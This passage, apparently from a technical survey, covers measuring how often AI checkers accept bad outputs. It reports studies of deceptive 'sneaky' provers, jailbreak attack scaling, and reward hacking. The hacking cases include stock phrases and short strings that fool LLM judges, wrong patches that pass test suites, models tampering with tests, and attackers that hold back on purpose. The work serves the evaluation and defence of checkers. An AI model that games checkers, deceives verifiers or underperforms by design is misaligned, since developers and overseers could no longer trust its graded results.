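Parulekar and Liu's loss for a single estimate is the integral, from t = p to t = p̂, of

(t − p) / (t + ε)^α.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much larger the loss is for an estimate that is too low than for one that is too high. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's loss, apart from ε, and the loss for the low estimate is almost five times as large.

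The new estimator applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. It scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. At each level, it randomly perturbs the surviving activations, using a distribution fitted to ordinary activations to keep them realistic. This greatly reduces the problem of zero estimates, but the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input.

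With α at 1.5, the new method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD came first. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, and a loss that mainly penalizes underestimates adds little penalty for this. People deciding whether to rely on a checker may well prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, but the less biased one may suit them better when they are choosing which of many possible failures to investigate.

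The comparison is least certain for the rarest targets. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four hits, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds.

### Lower bounds that are certain

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers to a single fixed prompt, one that never exceeds the true rate. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so its possible answers form a tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, labels partial answers as harmful or harmless, and once an answer becomes harmful it stays harmful. Adding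 up the probabilities of all the harmful branches would give the exact rate, but the full tree is far too large to explore.

The algorithm explores the branches that seem most promising, based on the model's activations and each branch's probability. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a lower bound on the true rate. If the search is poorly guided, the bound is looser but still valid. A Clopper-Pearson bound, by contrast, holds only with a stated level of confidence.

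The table gives results for two harmful requests. Each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens in total, and the models sampled at temperature 1 from their ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Model | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4 | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Random sampling found no harmful answers within this budget, so its lower limits are zero. The certain bounds are positive but very far below the upper limits.

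A lower bound can prove that a system's failure rate is too high. For example, if the rules allowed a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ for the first request, Llama 3.2 3B would certainly break them. A lower bound can't prove that the rate is low enough, because the unexplored branches might all be harmful. The same tree could in principle give an upper bound, by subtracting from 1 the total probability of the finished answers that the judge labels harmless. For this bound to fall below 10⁻⁶, those answers would have to hold more than 99.9999% of the probability, which is infeasible when long answers can vary in so many ways.

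The certainty also depends on the judge. For both requests in the table, the judge was a list of forbidden terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

The method could also apply to a checker that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Such a checker may accept a flawed proof on some runs and reject it on others, and searching its possible outputs would give a guaranteed lower bound on how often it accepts that proof.

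### Larger models, but not yet checkers

Several groups applied these methods to larger models in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots give harmful answers to a fixed request. The guided source was a copy of the same chatbot with its activations shifted to make it less safe. The chatbots were fairly small models with public weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The method matched the results of random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

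Their work also shows that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

Kim and colleagues looked for mistakes that models made on school mathematics questions generated from templates. They needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling, because the mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of question. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction in the question was 2/7.

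Yang and colleagues studied the rarest events that have reliable reference values, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even when the computation for training the guided source is included. They also tried the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly edits a complete answer and accepts or rejects each edit. That approach produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

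Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied multilevel splitting to two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. They estimated that a random prompt leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the highest reasoning settings they tried for each. Each estimate took at most 3,700 queries. They compared the method with random sampling only for more common events and limit their claims about its accuracy to that range.

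None of these studies measures a separate checker, such as a proof grader or a filter. Angell and colleagues come closest, since their chatbots act as their own checkers. Importance sampling looks feasible for a proof grader. D could be the flawed proofs that a language model writes for a fixed set of problems, and G could be the same model after training to write flawed proofs that pass. Both versions give every proof a probability, so the tester can compute the weights. The model will also write some correct proofs, so somebody would have to judge which accepted proofs are flawed. The tester would then have to divide the result by the share of the original model's proofs that are flawed. Human attackers can't serve as G, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a particular proof.

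### The need for an input distribution

All of these methods require the tester to specify in advance where the inputs come from. Importance sampling uses d(x) in every weight, splitting must stay consistent with D at every step, and the lower bounds that hold with certainty apply to a single prompt. This choice can matter more than the quality of the estimator. Eshra and colleagues built their random prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and replacing that model with another changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Neither model gave consistently higher estimates.

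A small change in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the chatbot. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

An attacker doesn't draw from D. In the worked example, the estimated false acceptance rate is one in a million, but the search fooled the checker in 100 of its 1,000 attempts. If the threat model allows that search, the same data imply a soundness error of roughly 10% or more. The weights make the estimate correct for D by removing the effect of the attacker's skill, so the estimate doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

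Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution that gives some probability to every input that could arise in deployment. Every possible failure would then contribute to the rate. Kaur's objection still applies, though, because an attacker may easily find an input that the distribution almost never produces.

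## Training models to fool the checker

Importance weights take an attacker's skill out of the estimate. To measure the skill itself, a tester can train a model as the attacker, usually in three steps:

1. Freeze the checker, so that its behaviour stays the same throughout the test.
2. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker submits items, earns a reward whenever the checker accepts a bad one, and gradually produces more of whatever earned rewards.
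3. Stop the training, run the attacker on new problems, and count the bad items that the checker accepts.

The last step is to estimate the attacker's success rate, s(A,b), by ordinary sampling. If the checker accepts a bad item on 100 of 500 new problems, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 16.6% to 23.8%. If the threat model allows this attacker, the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the soundness error ε(b).

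The training itself is harder to treat as a sample because it is one campaign, meaning a complete adaptive search in which each attempt may build on the last. Ten thousand rejections during training are therefore not ten thousand independent trials, and a second run with a different random seed may produce a much better or worse attacker. The tester also has to know which items are bad without relying on the checker, which is why many of these experiments use mathematics problems with known answers.

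### Prover-verifier games

Anil and colleagues tried this design in 2021 on very small problems. In one of them, a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a single plus sign, and a verifier network must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can see only part of the grid, so a prover network sends it a message about where to look. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "blue", even if the plus is red.

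They trained one verifier against this prover and another alongside a prover that always argued for the right answer. They then froze both verifiers and attacked each one, both by training the prover further and by adjusting the messages directly with a numerical optimiser. Both verifiers still recognised every blue plus. The verifier trained against an adversary kept a specificity (the share of bad cases it rejects) of 1, or 0.99 in one of the tests, while the other's was 0.

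Freezing the verifier matters because a verifier that trains alongside its prover can do well without checking anything. The prover's messages may have some quirk that gives away the wrong answers, and the verifier may learn to spot it. Once the verifier is frozen, the prover can drop the quirk and the verifier can't adapt. Even after a perfect result, Anil and colleagues warned that the verifier might still accept some incorrect proofs that are difficult to find.

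In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played the game with language models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained a prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. Both models restarted from their initial weights in every round, so only the mixture of solutions changed between rounds.

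The sneaky prover needed more training steps to succeed as the rounds went on. But one model was playing both roles, and the helpful role might have been holding the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were only ever sneaky, and set them against verifiers from five rounds. They tried three rewards:

- the verifier's score relative to the average for that problem, with the sign reversed for correct solutions and a flat penalty for any solution that scored below average;
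- the verifier's score for an incorrect solution, and a fixed penalty for a correct one;
- the verifier's score alone, whether the solution was correct or not.

With the first two rewards, an attack counted as a success once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. With the third, it counted once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds and against larger verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth, two of the three rewards produced successful attacks until round 4.

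These results measure robustness by how much training an attack takes, which is useful to a defender whose attackers have limited compute. They don't give a false acceptance rate, and the results for the larger verifiers are null results from searches that stopped at 8,000 steps. The results also depended on the reward. When Kirchner and colleagues ran the whole game with the second reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, so the verifier appeared to get weaker. They describe their attacks as far from complete and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family.

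### Advocates for the wrong answer

Training an attacker is expensive, and many tests instead instruct a model to deceive. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They used a dialogue from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) that was designed for honest provers. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can examine one at a time. The verifier then accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds.

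In the deceptive version, Zhang and colleagues gave the prover the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 dialogues. In a second test, they also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed the prover to keep up a convincing defence. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 dialogues. The difference between the two tests could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The table compares these results with dialogues in which the prover honestly tried to answer. "Accepted" means that the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions.

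| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to deceive | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 198 (6%) | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to deceive and given advice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 198 (9%) | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, honest | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
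| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, honest | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, honest | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, honest | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Zhang and colleagues say that the deceptive tests cover two particular strategies, so they don't estimate the input their theorem needs, which is the chance of a false acceptance against every adaptive prover. Their data support this caution, because Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA, a higher rate than when Sonnet was trying to deceive it. The samples are small, but question difficulty could explain the difference. Honest mistakes occur on questions that are hard for Sonnet and probably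 for Haiku too, while the deliberate falsehoods were spread over all 198 questions, including ones where the wrong options are easy to rule out.

An attacker who can choose the question will choose a hard one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers even though Sonnet wasn't trying to deceive it. Haiku accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's right answers. A threat model for this kind of checker should therefore specify who picks the question. If the attacker does, the 6% and 9% are poor estimates of what even an unskilled attacker could achieve.

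Researchers use the term consultancy for this arrangement, in which a single advocate answers a judge's questions. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which a single advocate had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with this advocate than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. Accuracy combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so these comparisons don't give a false acceptance rate. Debate also changes the checker, because the judge gets help from an opponent. A test with a single advocate is closer to the situation of a checker that receives each proof or answer from one source, without that help.

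### Reinforcement learning as an unplanned search

Most training against checkers has nothing to do with testing them. Developers improve a model's mathematics and programming by rewarding it whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. In a common version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and each answer gets an advantage,

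(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the formula does not include whether an answer is actually correct. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it exactly as it would a right one, so every such run is also a search for the checker's mistakes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors in this kind of training and concludes that the damage depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one study of competition mathematics, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and a model-based one accepted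 33.6% of them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw of this sort when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, little more than a stock phrase for introducing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had been given the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses that contained no answer, some of them only punctuation, on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the average false acceptance rate was 66.2% for Llama 3 70B, 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged only 9.0%. An attacker would use the most effective of the ten responses, which GPT-4o accepted 28.9% of the time and Claude 4 4.1%.

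Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges on 20,000 extra examples of answers cut off after the first sentence, which brought the false acceptance rate for the ten responses close to zero. This result is evidence only about those ten responses and others like them. Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment in which researchers hardened judges against short strings found by an automatic search. False acceptances fell greatly during training, but a new search against the hardened judges found strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. To find out whether a repair has worked, a tester therefore has to run a new search against the repaired judge.

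Test suites for software have similar weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each submission is a patch (a change to the code), and the checker is a set of tests that the patched program must pass. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker found wrong patches that passed on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Those figures come from an early version of Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). The November 2026 version corrects the overall rate to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks.

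Checking the labels led to the correction. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, had produced passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of them every such patch was the project's official fix or equivalent to it. Rajan now counts a patch only if it behaves differently from the official fix when both run on the same inputs. This can still overstate the attacker's success, because a patch may differ from the official fix and still be correct. A stricter count includes only tasks where the difference appears on an input that the bug report describes.

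| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the fix | Tasks where it differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the official fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, and as Rajan points out, the rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The attacker also did much better when the prompt included the first 30 lines of the official fix, which a real attacker might not have. Each figure is a share of tasks. On any one task the tests are deterministic, so a wrong patch that passes once will pass every time.

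A repaired test suite can still pass wrong patches. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a related collection, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and confirmed that wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of the 100.

None of these models had been trained to attack tests, and a model can exploit a weak test without being told to. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, differed in text from the official fix, and came from a collection that developers had used to train a coding model. A language model judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong, and other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Some of the wrong patches contained special cases for the exact inputs used in the tests. These percentages are shares of accepted patches,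 not false acceptance rates, but they matter for training because the collection presented the wrong patches as examples of success.

Submissions can also become harder to check as models improve, even if nobody is exploiting the checker. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B (true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while stronger models made a mistake early on and then reasoned consistently from it.

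This comparison suggests that a false acceptance rate measured on last year's submissions may be much too low for this year's. But both models were meant to give correct answers, and the comparison doesn't follow one model through training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far tests on fixed answers understate the problem during training.

### Flaws planted on purpose

The true soundness error of a real checker is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of it a training run has found. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided this problem by starting with a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and adding a flaw to it. In most of the experiments below, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word or phrase, so an attacker who knew the phrase would succeed every time. The models were not told about the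 phrase and received only the checker's rewards.

| Planted flaw | Model in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, base versions | Exploited, with accuracy ending at 0.6% and 2.0% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | Never found |
| Accepts an answer containing "python" half the time | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, base versions | Not exploited |
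| Accepts any answer containing "reason step by", a phrase in 12.8% of answers at the start | OLMo3-7B | Exploited, with accuracy ending at 2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "let me verify", a phrase in 5.9% of answers at the start | OLMo3-7B | Not exploited, with accuracy ending at 89% |
| Accepts any answer whose length falls in a set range | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, base versions | Partly exploited, with a false acceptance rate mostly below 30% |

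The instruction-tuned model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the checker appeared to have a false acceptance rate of zero. A full run in these experiments produces 128,000 answers (four answers to each of 64 questions at each of 500 steps). If 10,000 of them were wrong and the checker rejected every one, a careless use of the rule of three would put the false acceptance rate below 0.03%, even though the soundness error is 100%.

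Egashira and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how common the phrase is at the start and whether answers that contain it tend to be right. A phrase that accompanies right answers becomes more common as the model improves. A rare phrase that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear, because the model is also learning to earn the reward by answering correctly. Ordinary training is therefore a weaker search for phrases that fool the checker than a dedicated attack. A model rewarded only for wrong answers would gain nothing from learning to answer correctly, and might well have kept "let me verify".

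The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true value, whether above or below it, and its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. When Egashira and colleagues changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse. The lower f(D) did not mean that the flaw was harder to exploit.

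Gupta and Joshi report a similar experiment with biases that researchers had planted in language-model judges. Models learned to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps, so a tester who stopped after 50 steps would have found none of them. The models never exploited the other two.

### Why a trained attacker may fall short

A trained attacker's success rate can be far below the soundness error for several reasons, and a larger budget helps with only some of them.

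Sparse reward is the easiest problem to quantify. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Suppose an untrained attacker has a one in a million chance of fooling the checker on each attempt. The probability that it never succeeds in 128,000 attempts is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%, in which case the training has no effect. Three million attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. More attempts can therefore solve the problem when the initial chance is small, but if it is as low as one in a trillion, no realistic budget will be enough.

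Training provers on a more detailed signal than the verifier's accept-or-reject verdict can help where more attempts can't. Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky provers on the verifier's numerical score, which distinguishes near misses from other failures. Real attackers may see only the verdict, so if a prover trained on the score fools the verifier, that proves little about whether real attackers could. If it fails, though, that is somewhat stronger evidence of soundness than a failure by a prover trained without the score.

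Optimisation can also fail when there is plenty of signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a model against the same judge ten times with different random seeds. In five of the runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, mostly with empty answers. If each run has a one-in-two chance of finding the flaw, a tester who does one run will miss it half the time, and one who does five will miss it about 3% of the time. Fresh runs are a better use of the budget here than a longer run, because a run that has settled into some other behaviour may stay there. Rajan's results show the same benefit from repetition. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and on 35 different tasks across the three.

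Trying a different attack method may reveal more than repeating the same one. Gupta and Joshi mention a model for scoring reasoning steps that withstood gradient-based attacks, but that another model then learned to exploit through reinforcement learning. Testing with gradient-based attacks alone would have suggested that the scorer was sound.

More attempts won't make up for an attacker's lack of ability. If fooling the checker takes a subtle error in algebra and the attacker makes only crude ones, all its attempts will fail for the same reason. The comparisons by Rajan and by Zhou and colleagues both show how much a stronger model can change the result. A developer can solve this problem by paying for a better attacker, unless they are already using the strongest model available. In that case, the result may hold only until somebody releases a stronger model.

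Blind spots are harder to detect, because they can affect the attacker, the checker and the labels together. An attacker that shares a misconception with the checker won't recognise it as an opportunity. When told to argue for something false, it will pick a claim that it can tell is false, and the checker may be able to tell as well. This is another possible reason why Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its deliberate ones. Similarity can also help the attacker, however. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and they suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. (They couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.)

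If the model that supplies the labels shares the checker's blind spot, successful attacks go uncounted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the separate judge meant to supply the correct labels. A larger budget would only have produced more unrecognised successes. Using attackers and labels from other sources is a better remedy, although models from different companies share many errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading judges was worth only about two independent votes. Where they are available, labels from running a program or checking a known answer avoid the problem.

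Attackers may also tend to look for the same kinds of flaw. Rajan gave an AI agent an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks and told it to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It fooled none of the graders. Rajan also took correct results for 40 of the tasks and spoiled them mechanically, for example by rescaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the graders accepted results that were clearly wrong, including four that the agent had attacked without success. The agent had been looking for shortcuts, but these graders had overly loose tolerances or fields they never checked.

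Finally, the attacking model may refuse the task, argue half-heartedly for the wrong answer, or deliberately hold back. In the tests on GPQA Diamond, the prover never switched to the correct answer, but this doesn't show that it argued for the wrong one as well as it could. Reinforcement learning offers some protection, because rewarding a success makes serious attempts more likely. But if the model never makes a serious attempt, there is no success to reward, and more training won't help.

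If a tester already has some successful attacks, training the attacker to imitate them before it starts to search can help where more training steps can't. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, models could earn rewards by tampering with the tests, and two of eight learned to do so from rewards alone. Six models were also trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain such tampering. Two of these six began to tamper within 100 steps, while the other four did so rarely or never, although they had the same opportunity.

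## How false acceptance grows with attempts and attacker skill

An attacker can get more bad items past a checker by making more attempts, even without becoming more skilled. The size of the increase depends on how the chance of acceptance varies from one bad item to another. Suppose two checkers each accept 1% of bad items on the first attempt, and an attacker may submit every item 100 times. The first checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting any bad item on each attempt, so it accepts a given item at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The second always accepts the same 1% of bad items and never accepts the rest, so after 100 attempts it has still accepted only 1% of them.

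Let θ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given item. With independent attempts, the share of items that get through at least once in N attempts is

1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ],

where E stands for the average over items. The mean of θ determines the result for one attempt, but for more than one the spread matters too. For a given mean, the attacker does best when θ is the same for every item. Otherwise some attempts go to waste on items that would have got through anyway. In the two middle rows of the table, θ follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its mean is again 1%.

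| How θ varies between items | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 1% for every item | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1 and β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% of items always pass and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Most of the data on repeated attempts come from chatbots, which act as their own checkers. The attacker has a set of harmful requests and may reword them at each attempt. A request counts as broken if any attempt gets a harmful answer.

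### Extrapolating from 100 attempts

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of repeated attacks on several chatbots, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. But the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts shrank much more slowly, roughly following a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. This happens because the easy requests are broken early, leaving the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law requires a particular distribution of very hard requests: near zero, the density of θ must be proportional to θ^(b − 1).

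One chatbot, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the pattern. Every request in the attack succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no large group of very hard requests, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a model of this kind for forecasting. Their method, SABER, assumes that θ follows a beta distribution across requests, so its density is proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). Multiplying this by (1 − θ)ᴺ only raises the second exponent by N, so the average is a ratio of two beta functions. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, the unbroken share is

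E[(1 − θ)ᴺ] = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

When N is large, the last ratio is close to N^(−α). The share of requests broken within N attempts is therefore approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The exponent α controls how fast the unbroken share falls. A small α means that many requests have a θ near zero, so extra attempts achieve less. The approximation is accurate only when N is much larger than β. For the second row of the table and 100 attempts, it gives 1% instead of 50%. Feng and colleagues correct for such cases by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives the correct 50% here. In their experiments β was usually below 2, and the uncorrected formula was then accurate to within about one percentage point from 20 attempts onwards.

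To make a forecast, the tester tries each request n times, fits α and β to the success counts, and records the share S of requests broken at least once. The forecast share broken after N attempts is 1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α. If 100 attempts break 80% of the requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests, making 100 attempts at each and forecasting the result of 1,000. They used three attack methods, two chatbots (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges, for 12 combinations in all. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and its worst was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true θ, was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that if 100 attempts at a request fail, no later attempt will succeed.

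These checkers were weak, with 1,000 attempts breaking more than 70% of the requests in all 12 combinations, so SABER may be less accurate for a checker that rarely fails. If every attempt fails, SABER can't make a useful forecast, because the best-fitting α is as close to zero as possible and the forecast is then zero for any number of attempts.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, can make a forecast even when no attempt has succeeded, because they measure probabilities instead of counting successes. A chatbot might refuse a prompt in every test and still have a one in a million chance of answering it. Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance p that it will reply with a particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues ask how high the largest p is likely to be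 in a set of prompts much larger than the one they tested:

1. Calculate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

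Let p be the highest risk among a set of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for a wide class of distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. A chatbot's risks may not follow such a distribution. Suppose they do, and p is 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 0.2%) for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about 1.7%) for 100,000.

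For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

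The chance that at least one of many prompts will produce the sentence can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work. Forecasts of this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, based on 1,000 test prompts, were off by an average factor of about 20.

The forecast relies on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive.

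### Power laws that turn exponential

Later work found that an attack can change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried an extra string of text designed to defeat the chatbot's safety training. With plain requests, the unbroken share followed a power law. With the extra text it could fall much faster, in proportion to

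k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν and μ are constants and k is the number of attempts. The exponential factor soon dominates if μ is above zero.

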